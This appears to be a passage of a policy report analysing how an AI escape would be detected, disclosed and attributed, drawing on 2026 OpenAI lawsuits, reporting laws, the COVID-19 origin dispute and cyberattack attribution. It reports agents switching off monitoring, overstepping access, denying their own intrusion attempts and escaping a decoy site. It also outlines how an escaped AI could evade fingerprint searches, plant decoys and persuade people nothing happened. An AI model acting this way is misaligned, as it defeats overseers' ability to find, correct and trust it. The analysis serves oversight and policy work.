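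According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The figure counts losses of control, not cyberattacks, but Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and most people will remember the figure as a count of attacks.

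Companies deciding whether to report a suspected escape to a state official have presumably noticed what happened to that number. Holding back may not protect a company either. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says that it briefed Bonta's office several times, that it has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

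Destroying the evidence would be riskier still. On 4 August, state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) to keep everything relating to the pre-release model, the company's internal reviews and any earlier intrusion by its agents. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could also produce nothing if the parties settle first, and either way it would take far too long to help during an escape.

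Other states' suits concern different harms. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that the chatbot had coached users to harm themselves or others. Florida has gone further than California by asking a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

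In a lawsuit, each side also benefits from a different account of what the AI did. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety. A defendant has a stronger case if nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. Schneier, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, compares this defense to a dog owner saying "the dog went rogue" after it bites someone. So a company that has already admitted an incident gains by emphasizing the AI's independence, and its critics gain by downplaying it.

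California had a large financial reason to leave OpenAI alone. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company anyway, but a lawsuit costs the state far less than closing the industry's data centres would.

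### Governments that would rather not know

On Monday 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay, Trump published a series of posts calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He likened it to global warming and the investigation into his links with Russia, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He also told a Los Angeles technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

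ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports Trump's reasons. He said that slowing down would let China overtake the United States, and that the companies' motives were suspect because industry leaders do not normally ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, and cited his administration's record of stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, so Trump was not opposed to intervening against a particular AI. The economic worry was also real, as share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of slower data-centre construction.

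Trump was denying the danger of a takeover. He wasn't denying that agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the two positions are compatible. But his use of the word "hoax" would make a real escape harder for him to announce, because he would be confirming something close to what he had ridiculed, to supporters who had heard him call the people warning of it traitors.

His position has softened in practice. On 29 September he signed a White House accord with six technology companies, which promised internal controls and outside auditors. NPR notes that the agreement is nonbinding, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a promise to "self-police" that Trump considers the best balance between progress and safety. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. In November, Markwayne Mullin, his homeland security secretary, quickly blamed AI for outages that had ordinary causes.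 There is no evidence that Mullin was trying to shift blame, but a government might find it convenient to blame an AI when its own equipment fails.

Many of Trump's supporters would probably take their view of an escape from him. He had at various times backed both liberal and conservative policies on the same issues, so for *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope told some Republicans that he supported the liberal version and others that he supported the conservative one. Many moved in whichever direction he was said to favour, especially strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics. Voters face no direct harm from a mistaken opinion about policy, but *More Than Words* (2023), by Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, examined a physical danger. It used mobile phone locations in Brazil and found that after President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the risks of COVID-19,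 social distancing weakened in areas that supported him compared with areas that did not. Brazilians could see neighbours falling ill, whereas people might see no sign of an escaped AI for weeks, so a leader's word would count for more.

Trump's posts made him less likely to announce an escape, but they could also make such an announcement more persuasive. People who distrust Amodei would be more likely to believe it coming from Trump, and would find it harder to call it a plot by AI companies.

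Chinese officials were warning about a different AI danger in the same days. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI threatened national security because foreign powers could use it to disturb social order. Gulf News reported that he singled out the hacking abilities of two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber. An official with that view would naturally take an escaped American model for an American attack. If the escaped model were Chinese, Beijing would have the same motives for silence as in the first weeks of COVID-19, and would also worry about showing a rival that it had lost control.

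Americans might misread a Chinese model in the same way. In October the AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The upload attempt could have been agent misbehaviour or a deliberate feature, and people worried about Chinese spying will lean towards the second explanation.

Some governments would gain by making an escape public. Australia used the Medicare breach to support its case when it joined more than 20 other countries on 21 September in calling for international controls on frontier AI, the most advanced models. A less scrupulous government could invent or exaggerate an escape to get a rival to shut down its data centres. A state caught hacking could also claim that one of its AIs had escaped. Governments therefore have reason to doubt announcements of an escape as well as denials, and either will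 be easier to believe from a government that had not already taken a position on AI.

### The AI as a source of doubt

An escaped AI may itself benefit if people don't believe it exists, and may have some ability to keep them from believing it.

The simplest way for an AI to hide an escape is to interfere with the evidence. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An AI can also give a false account of itself without planning to deceive. NewCore, an AI agent security company, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its staff accounts. When asked, Grok Bot denied the attempts and found no record of them in its history.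 The most likely explanation is a badly designed memory, but an investigator who relied on the agent's account would still have been misled.

An escaped AI could also argue that no escape had happened. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The comparison with canvassers is more informative because it involved real money. Persuading someone to give to charity is different from persuading a minister to disbelieve an intelligence report, but an escaped AI wouldn't need to win the argument. The rival explanations for its traces are mostly plausible, and it would only have to keep several of them in circulation, perhaps under many names, until the chance to respond had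 passed.

No incident in 2026 involved an AI campaigning to deny its own existence. Even so, the possibility could do harm by giving people who believe in an escape an excuse to dismiss honest sceptics as bots. The security specialists who doubted Amodei's prediction had sensible technical objections. After an escape, governments would need people like them to look for flaws in the evidence, and those people would need to be able to prove their identity.

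### What the law makes companies report

Lawmakers can require companies to disclose an escape. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes a similar duty. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents.

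| Rule | Deadline | Would a full escape that had hurt nobody count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably on similar terms |
| EU code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, the code expressly includes a model copying out its own files |

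California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft or copying of a model's files, or loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI escaped and stayed on rented machines without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only under the deception category, and could dispute whether the model had deceived anyone. New York's bill was much clearer when the legislature passed it in 2025. It listed the escape of a model's files as an incident, and the reporting period began once the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

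When the reporting deadline starts to run is crucial for a suspected escape. In California it runs from the discovery of the incident, and under the EU code it runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that wants to understand more of the facts first, as OpenAI did in August, can delay the point at which it counts as having discovered anything.

OpenAI had the breach on record by 12 August, so the EU timetable would have required a report by the 17th, more than three weeks before Services Australia got its email. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, and lawyers could argue over whether the code covers a prototype that OpenAI never released. SB 53 would probably not have applied, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI has described the agent as breaking into a website rather than deceiving the company.

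Australia had no reporting rule. On 10 November its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that AI companies will have to report misbehaviour and security incidents, and that a new regulator will be able to penalise them heavily. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI from causing harm. That could make companies afraid to report incidents, but according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, those that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

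Under all of these rules, reports go first to an official body, not to the public. California exempts them from its public records law. This is sensible for security flaws that nobody has repaired yet, but compulsory reporting then moves the decision about whether to go public from a company to a government, which may have its own reasons for keeping quiet. Compulsory reporting also doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the escape.

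### People on the inside

If a company noticed an escape and kept quiet, its staff would be the most likely people to reveal it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who found the logs of an escape would probably be covered, but a researcher on another team who overheard the engineer might not be.

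California's complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and Bonta's office has publicly appealed for information. An earlier episode suggests how employees may weigh the risk of speaking up. In October 2025, two advocates of AI regulation complained that OpenAI had subpoenaed their private communications. One was Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, which had supported SB 53. Kwon replied that the subpoenas concerned a lawsuit with Elon Musk and were standard procedure. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tactic. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as prefacing his remarks with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

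If someone risks their job to warn of an escape, that is good evidence that they believe it but weaker evidence that they are right, especially if they have seen only part of the logs and the company won't release the rest.

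## What does the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 show?

People often confuse the question of whether a dangerous new virus existed with the question of where COVID-19 came from. Laboratories around the world confirmed within weeks that the virus existed, although people argued for years about how dangerous it was. Governments and scientists still disagree about its origin nearly seven years later. The early evidence on both questions was in Wuhan, under the control of the same authorities. They soon lost control of the evidence that the virus existed, but they have kept control of much of the evidence about its origin.

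### The first warnings

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a group chat of doctors that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS, a coronavirus disease that had killed 774 people in the 2003 epidemic. According to *Social Media User Behavior and Emotions during Crisis Events*, he added an hour later that tests had confirmed a coronavirus but had not yet identified its type. On 3 January the police reprimanded him for spreading false rumours and, as *Truth Distancing?* recounts, made him sign a document admitting that he had "seriously disrupted social order". Seven other doctors received similar reprimands.

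Li's first message was wrong on a detail. It said the disease was SARS, but the virus was a new relative of the one that causes SARS. When China's Supreme People's Court defended the eight doctors on 28 January, it conceded that a mechanical reading of the law could make the SARS claim a fabrication, according to *Communication Mechanisms and Implications of the COVID-19 Risk Event*. Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February, aged 34. The following month a national inquiry called the reprimand inappropriate, China Daily reported, and the police revoked it. Somebody warning of an escaped AI could easily make a similar mistake, such as naming the wrong model or calling a breakout an escape. Anyone who wanted to silence the warning could then call it false and be technically right.

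The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak without Li's help. Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. By the end of that day, Taiwan's disease control agency had emailed WHO, a mailing list for disease outbreaks had posted a translation of the news report, and WHO's China office had spotted a public bulletin. All three routes began with something Wuhan officials had written for hospitals or the public. This chronology comes from *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which held its inquiry at the request of WHO's member states.

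Officials released the scientific evidence more slowly. Three state laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by 3 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*, but the government held it back for more than a week. An Associated Press investigation, reported in South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, blamed mainly strict controls on information and competition within the Chinese public health system. WHO praised China in public while its officials complained in private. According to Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), they acknowledged that China was technically meeting its obligations under international law. An AI developer could likewise say nothing for two weeks and still comply with California's reporting law.

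### A genome that any laboratory could use

On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, published the virus's genome on a website where virologists share information, before the health authorities did. ABC News' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins* reports that China's top health official ordered Zhang's laboratory closed a day after he wrote a memo urging the authorities to act quickly.

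The genome is a string of about 30,000 letters. A laboratory that has it can make short pieces of DNA that match parts of the virus. A PCR test uses these pieces to copy any matching genetic material in a patient's sample until there is enough to detect. WHO published a protocol for such a test on 13 January, two days after Zhang's release. Thai scientists had already found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but, as CBS News reported, they had no Chinese sequence to match it against. Thailand announced her case on the 13th, the first confirmed outside China.

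The Thai scientists had their own patient and their own equipment, so they did not have to trust the Chinese government. An invented sequence would have matched no patients, but Zhang's matched patients in one country after another. Each match was independent evidence of the kind the sceptical government needed in the earlier example, which ten agencies studying one developer's logs could not have provided.

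The genome was useful only because people could see it. On 28 December, two weeks before Zhang's release, the Beijing virologist Lili Ren had submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a US government database. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* describes how investigators later found the submission. The Sun Journal reported that the sequence never became accessible to researchers searching GenBank. The US government therefore had evidence of the virus, but none of its health officials knew to look for it. Logs of an AI's escape could likewise sit unnoticed on a cloud company's servers.

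### From confirmation to alarm

It took longer to settle whether the virus spread between people. According to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*, Chinese health officials warned in a closed conference call on 14 January of a major public health event, while the WHO said in a news release that day that there was no clear evidence of spread between people. On 20 January a prominent Chinese doctor, Zhong Nanshan, confirmed on national television that people were infecting one another. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

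WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, then WHO's highest alert. A week later it agreed, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Those eight days mattered because the outbreak was growing quickly. According to The Daily Beast's *China Held Back One Key Bit of Information for Fighting COVID-19*, it grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January.

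When the committee recommended the declaration, it said that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries took strong measures. This was about as clear an official statement as anyone could expect that there was still time to respond. Every government heard it and knew that the others had too. Most did little for another six weeks, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments acted only after 11 March, when WHO began using the word "pandemic" and there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The word had no legal force at the time, and the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares emergencies, did not define it.

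The Panel gave two reasons for the delay. Governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the consequences were uncertain. The second reason misapplies the action threshold from the earlier example because it ignores how waiting affects the chance of success.

A few governments moved much sooner. Thailand activated its emergency centre by 4 January, Vietnam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a ministerial task force on 22 January, the day before its first confirmed case. The Panel's companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), notes that the early movers had mostly been through SARS or MERS, another coronavirus disease. Like the worried government in the earlier example, they saw the same public reports as everybody else but started with a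 higher estimate of the danger. They also already had response plans, which made it easier to act. Among the 28 countries the Panel reviewed, those that recognised the threat early and responded fully had far fewer deaths per head. Early recognition can't explain the whole difference, because the same countries were often better organised.

WHO had recommended no travel restrictions in January, but by 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had them, according to a count in *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Governments adopted similar measures at about the same time, but mostly acted separately.

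### Why people still disagreed about the danger

A PCR test can show that somebody has the virus, but not how likely it is to kill them. To estimate that, scientists had to know how many people it had infected. Early testing concentrated on people with symptoms who had travelled from Wuhan, so it missed much of the spread. Between 17 and 20 per cent of infected people never developed symptoms. Reasonable people could therefore accept that the virus existed and still differ widely about how dangerous it was, and most of them knew somebody who had caught it and been fine.

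Political leaders widened the disagreement. The Panel found that leaders who dismissed the scientific evidence eroded public trust and compliance, which fits what the Brazilian study of mobile phone locations found about Bolsonaro's supporters. Trust was a weakness even in countries that looked well prepared. The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, an academic scorecard of readiness for epidemics, but scored zero on its measure of public confidence in government.

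The danger of an escaped AI would be even harder to agree on than the danger of COVID-19. Full hospital wards eventually convinced the governments that had waited for such evidence. An AI that had spent a month quietly copying itself would have caused no comparably visible harm, and by the time it did, it might be too late to respond.

### Market or laboratory

According to the market hypothesis, the virus jumped from an animal to people at or near Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market, where traders sold live wild animals. Two studies linked 55 to 66 per cent of early confirmed cases to the market. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026), an Arabic account of the dispute, describes research in the journal *Science* that found two early lineages of the virus and inferred at least two separate jumps from animals. Two jumps would favour the market hypothesis, because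 infected animals could easily infect people twice in a few weeks, whereas a laboratory accident would have had to happen twice. Other scientists doubt the inference. Swabs from the market also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, but nobody has found an infected animal that was on sale there. The Panel thought that the market might only have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere.

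The laboratory hypothesis starts from the fact that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, collected bat coronaviruses related to SARS and experimented on them. American intelligence agencies reported that some of its researchers may not always have taken adequate precautions. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, a feature of its spike protein that its closest known relatives lack and that some people read as a sign of genetic engineering. The hypothesis does not require engineering, since a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting samples. However, the same agencies found no direct evidence that the institute had held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic, or that any particular accident had started it.

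Those who favor a market origin have to explain why the outbreak began in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and those who favor a laboratory origin have to explain why so many early cases clustered around a market selling live animals. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now if it existed. That argument would be strong if researchers had been free to look, but whoever holds the relevant samples decides what evidence becomes public. It also applies equally to the laboratory hypothesis, which lacks decisive evidence too.

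Some of the evidence may be gone because officials closed and cleaned the market between 31 December and 1 January. This was a sensible health measure, but it removed traces of the virus and its hosts. The Associated Press found signs that a team had visited the market on 25 December, six days before WHO learned of the outbreak. Any samples that team took from animals could be critical, but neither China nor WHO has publicly mentioned such a visit, and WHO told the AP that it was not aware of one.

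New documents keep coming out, but they have not settled the dispute. In October 2026 a campaign group published an email from October 2019 in which an American government virologist suggested giving a bat coronavirus spike a furin-like site. Hart pointed out in *New in the FOIA Files*, a newsletter by a supporter of the laboratory hypothesis, that nothing in the records shows that anybody did this, and that the team worked with particles that cannot reproduce.

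Early overconfidence made the argument more bitter. A paper in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020 concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct, and officials and journalists cited it to dismiss the laboratory hypothesis altogether. Its lead author, Kristian Andersen, had written privately to colleagues on 1 February that a laboratory escape was likely. He has since said that further evidence changed his mind, which is a good reason. But the message became public years later, after social media companies had removed posts making the same suggestion, and many readers took it as proof of a cover-up. Security experts who publicly rule out an AI escape while privately discussing it would run the same risk.

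### The inquiries

In early 2021 a joint team of Chinese and foreign scientists investigated in Wuhan. In its report that March, the team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and a jump through an intermediate animal the most likely route. Tedros said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more work. China rejected WHO's proposal for a second phase that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories.

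WHO then appointed a standing panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In June 2025 SAGO concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggested the virus had jumped from animals, according to Radio Univers' *Evidence points to animal origin of COVID-19, possibly from bats*, but it could neither prove nor rule out any hypothesis. When WHO (2025) announced the findings, it warned that SAGO had not received much of the information it needed. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes a critic who said the report "adds almost nothing" to what independent investigators had already found.

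According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, Tedros said China had withheld hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions in its laboratories. He said WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports, and that neither WHO nor SAGO had seen them.

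China's refusal to release the laboratory records is only weak evidence that the virus came from a laboratory. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government would withhold the records in 95 of 100 cases where a laboratory was the source, and in 85 of 100 cases where it was not. The refusal would then multiply the odds of a laboratory origin by only about 1.1. The second figure is high because the government also held back data from the market, and had reprimanded doctors and delayed publishing the genome before anyone was arguing about laboratories.

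A Chinese government white paper in April 2025 relied on the joint study's finding that a laboratory leak was "extremely unlikely", and suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States earlier than in China. In 2021, the Independent Panel had noted some signs that the virus was circulating outside China in late 2019, but also that nobody had ruled out contaminated samples.

| Body | Date | Most likely origin | Confidence |
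|---|---|---|---|
| German foreign intelligence service | 2020, revealed by the press in 2025 | Laboratory accident | 80 to 95 per cent |
| WHO–China joint study | March 2021 | Animal, through an intermediate species | Laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" |
| FBI | 2021 onwards | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 onwards | Research-related incident | Low |
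| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related incident | Low |
| Four other US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | 2021 onwards | Animal | Low in 2021 |
| SAGO | June 2025 | Animal | No hypothesis ruled out |

The American agencies disagreed although they could share far more with one another than with WHO. In American intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the information is thin or questionable, so the CIA's new position changed which way it leaned. *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026) quotes a government memo of 17 January 2025 that records the disagreement. Officials released the memo with the words "CIA has low confidence in this judgment" blacked out and restored them only later in 2026, although the CIA had announced its low confidence in January 2025.

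An older memo, from October 2023, shows how little the agencies were doing to resolve the matter. According to the memo, evidence that a Chinese laboratory held the virus, or a close relative, would significantly support a laboratory origin. The first two gaps in its list of missing intelligence are marked "No specific action planned". Outsiders should therefore be careful about counting agencies, because three that lean towards a laboratory after reading overlapping reports provide much less than three independent pieces of evidence.

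Allegations about the agencies' own conduct have also outlasted the evidence for them. In 2023 two committee chairmen in Congress passed on a whistleblower's claim that the CIA had paid six analysts to abandon their conclusion that the virus came from a laboratory. James Erdman, a CIA officer who himself accuses officials of interfering with inquiries into the origin, testified in May 2026 that "the analysts were not bribed". In *Nobody Needed a Bribe*, Hart (2026) withdrew the story, which his newsletter had repeated. Erdman also testified that the records his team held did not explain why a CIA draft changed from supporting a laboratory origin to taking a neutral position between 12 and 17 August 2021. Lyons-Weiler (2026) notes in *Judicial Watch Sues CIA over Access to Fauci Communications* that new information, a failed inference or pressure from above could each have caused the change.

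In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released 67 records under a title asserting that research funded by Anthony Fauci, a former senior US health official, had "sparked" COVID-19. Fauci denies misleading anyone, and thinks the evidence leans towards a natural origin but is not conclusive. *Tulsi Gabbard Opened the Fauci Files* (Lyons-Weiler, 2026) treats the release as vindicating people who suspected a cover-up, but concedes that it identifies neither a first infected laboratory worker nor an accident. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reported that US intelligence agencies still had no agreed conclusion. On 23 November, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) described a retired officer's challenge to Gabbard's former office, which maintained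 that it could release nothing more.

### Would an escaped AI be more like the virus or its origin?

The model file is the closest thing an escaped AI has to a genome. Without publishing the file, a developer could help others look for copies by sharing a fingerprint of it, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from the file. Practically no other file would produce the same string. A cloud company could then check the files on its own machines for a match, much as the Thai laboratory checked its own patient.

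An escaped AI would be harder to test for than the virus. Doctors could take a swab from a patient, but a cloud company generally doesn't read its customers' files, and may be unable to if the customers encrypt them. A PCR test tolerates most mutations because it looks for a few short stretches of the genome, whereas a fingerprint of a model's file changes completely if somebody alters a single number in it. People routinely change those numbers when they compress models to make them cheaper to run. A more forgiving test would compare a suspected copy's answers to a set of unusual questions with the original's, but the developer would have to let others question the original. Publishing the whole model would make checking easy, but it would also give everyone a copy of the dangerous AI.

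If the developer denied everything, investigators would need to seize a running copy, which would be like the first patient's sample. They could publish its fingerprint themselves, and a match on a server in another country would be evidence unfiltered by any company or government. Governments could then agree that copies of a particular model were running where they should not be.

They could not establish in the same way whether the AI was acting on its own, because a stolen copy and one that had sent itself out could be identical. Telling them apart would require the developer's logs, details of the account that paid for the server and perhaps a foreign agency's intercepts, all held by parties with something to lose. Investigating the origin of COVID-19 poses a similar problem. Like the market, the logs can disappear, as about a tenth of OpenAI's did before outsiders examined the Hugging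 Face attack.

Governments could fight COVID-19 without knowing its origin, because tests, lockdowns and vaccines worked the same whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. Some measures against an escaped AI also don't depend on the cause, such as switching off a server that is attacking others, but the larger ones do. If a thief was running the copies, police could arrest the thief. If a state was running them, a joint response might need that state's consent. If nobody was running them, there might be more copies that nobody could tell investigators about. A years-long dispute over who, if anyone, was running the copies would therefore harm the response far more than the dispute over the virus's origin harmed the response to the pandemic.

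### A virus cannot read the test protocol

Some virus variants evade particular tests through chance mutations, but an AI with internet access could evade detection deliberately. It could read a published fingerprint of its file and alter the file the same day, stop doing whatever investigators had described as suspicious, or leave a few copies for searchers to find so that they would think they had finished. Agents have already shown some of the necessary abilities. In October 2026, some of the agents probing Epoch AI's website recognised that investigators had moved them to a copy of the site, and found their way back to the real one.

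Responders to an AI escape would face a problem that virologists did not. More openness in January 2020 would have helped doctors find the virus and convince people that it existed. Publishing evidence of an escaped AI would also convince more people, but it would reveal to the AI what the searchers knew. A team that had located most of the copies would have good reason to keep quiet until it could shut them all down together. But the owners of the machines running those copies, and the governments with authority over them, would want to see the evidence before agreeing to a shutdown, and each additional person who saw it would make a leak more likely.

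The team could show the evidence to a few governments in confidence, but everyone else would then be in the same position as WHO, which knew that intelligence reports on the origin of COVID-19 existed and had to reach its conclusion without reading them. Secrecy would also become less useful as the AI's copies multiplied. Once there were too many to shut down at the same time, the searchers would need help from thousands of companies and would have to publish what to look for, even though the AI could read it too.

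## What does the attribution of cyberattacks show?

Governments that trace hackers now often face the same choice between convincing people and keeping what they know secret. Egloff (2019), in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia*, wrote that public attribution had gone in five years from "an incredibly rare event to a regular occurrence". Officials have accused North Korea, Russia and China of attacks, sometimes against the opinion of independent experts, and all three countries have denied the accusations. An escaped AI would probably look like another hacker to its victims at first, so investigators would start with the methods they already use.

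### From a trace to an accusation

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual process with three layers, although many people think investigators either solve a cyberattack or fail to. At the technical layer, investigators establish how the intruder got in and what it did. At the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with other information and test competing explanations of what kind of operation it was. At the strategic layer, senior officials judge who is responsible, why they did it and what to do about it.

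An investigation usually starts with an indicator of compromise, such as an internet address that hackers have used before or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Investigators then compare the intruder's code, rented servers, language and working hours with those of known groups. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, the evidence included servers that were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Hackers' mistakes can also help identify them. Nathaniel Hartley of the security firm CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy" from a hacking campaign to a man called Chen Ping, and then found Chen's online photo album. Pictures in a folder named "office" led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

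Certainty tends to fall as the questions get broader. Logs can show how somebody entered a network, but rarely why. Rid and Buchanan therefore put great weight on using many kinds of source. In 1998 American officials discovered that spies had been copying files from the Department of Defense, NASA and several universities. Investigators added intercepted communications and human sources to the digital traces, and checked old aerial images to see whether suspicious buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. They eventually concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. Few private companies could have gathered all this evidence.

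The effort investigators put into attribution also depends on the damage. If an intrusion causes no obvious harm, a company or agency may ignore it, or improve its defences without asking who was responsible. Investigators would have little reason to spend months on an AI that was quietly copying itself. After a dramatic attack they have more resources but less time, and politicians may have to decide before the analysts are ready.

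### Whether to say so in public

A government that knows who attacked it may still prefer to keep quiet. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) lists what the government has to weigh: the strength of its intelligence, what it would lose by revealing that intelligence, the severity of the attack, its relations with the accused, and what it could do next. Hackers who learn they are being watched can change their tools or abandon the operation, and the agency watching them may lose years of access.

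Egloff and Smeets describe a case in which proof was unusually easy to publish. On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car parked near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch government waited until 4 October to announce this, and then showed the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to a Moscow airport. Egloff and Smeets think publishing similar evidence would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking Russian military intelligence. Because nothing had leaked, the government could also choose when to go public and coordinate with allies. Russia still rejected the allegations.

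### How long official attribution takes

The table counts the days from an attack becoming public to the first formal accusation by the United States, Britain or the European Union.

| Attack | Became known | Formal accusation | Lag (days) | Who accused | Who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures: stolen and destroyed data | 24 Nov 2014 | 19 Dec 2014 | 25 | United States | North Korea |
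| WannaCry: malware demanding ransoms | 12 May 2017 | 19 Dec 2017 | 221 | United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand | North Korea |
| NotPetya: destructive malware that spread from Ukraine | 27 June 2017 | 15 Feb 2018 | 233 | Britain and the United States, with Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand | Russia |
| Olympic Destroyer: sabotage of the Winter Olympics | 9 Feb 2018 | 19 Oct 2020 | 983 | United States and Britain | Russia |
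| SolarWinds: spying through a software update | 13 Dec 2020 | 15 Apr 2021 | 123 | United States, with Australia, Britain and Canada | Russia |
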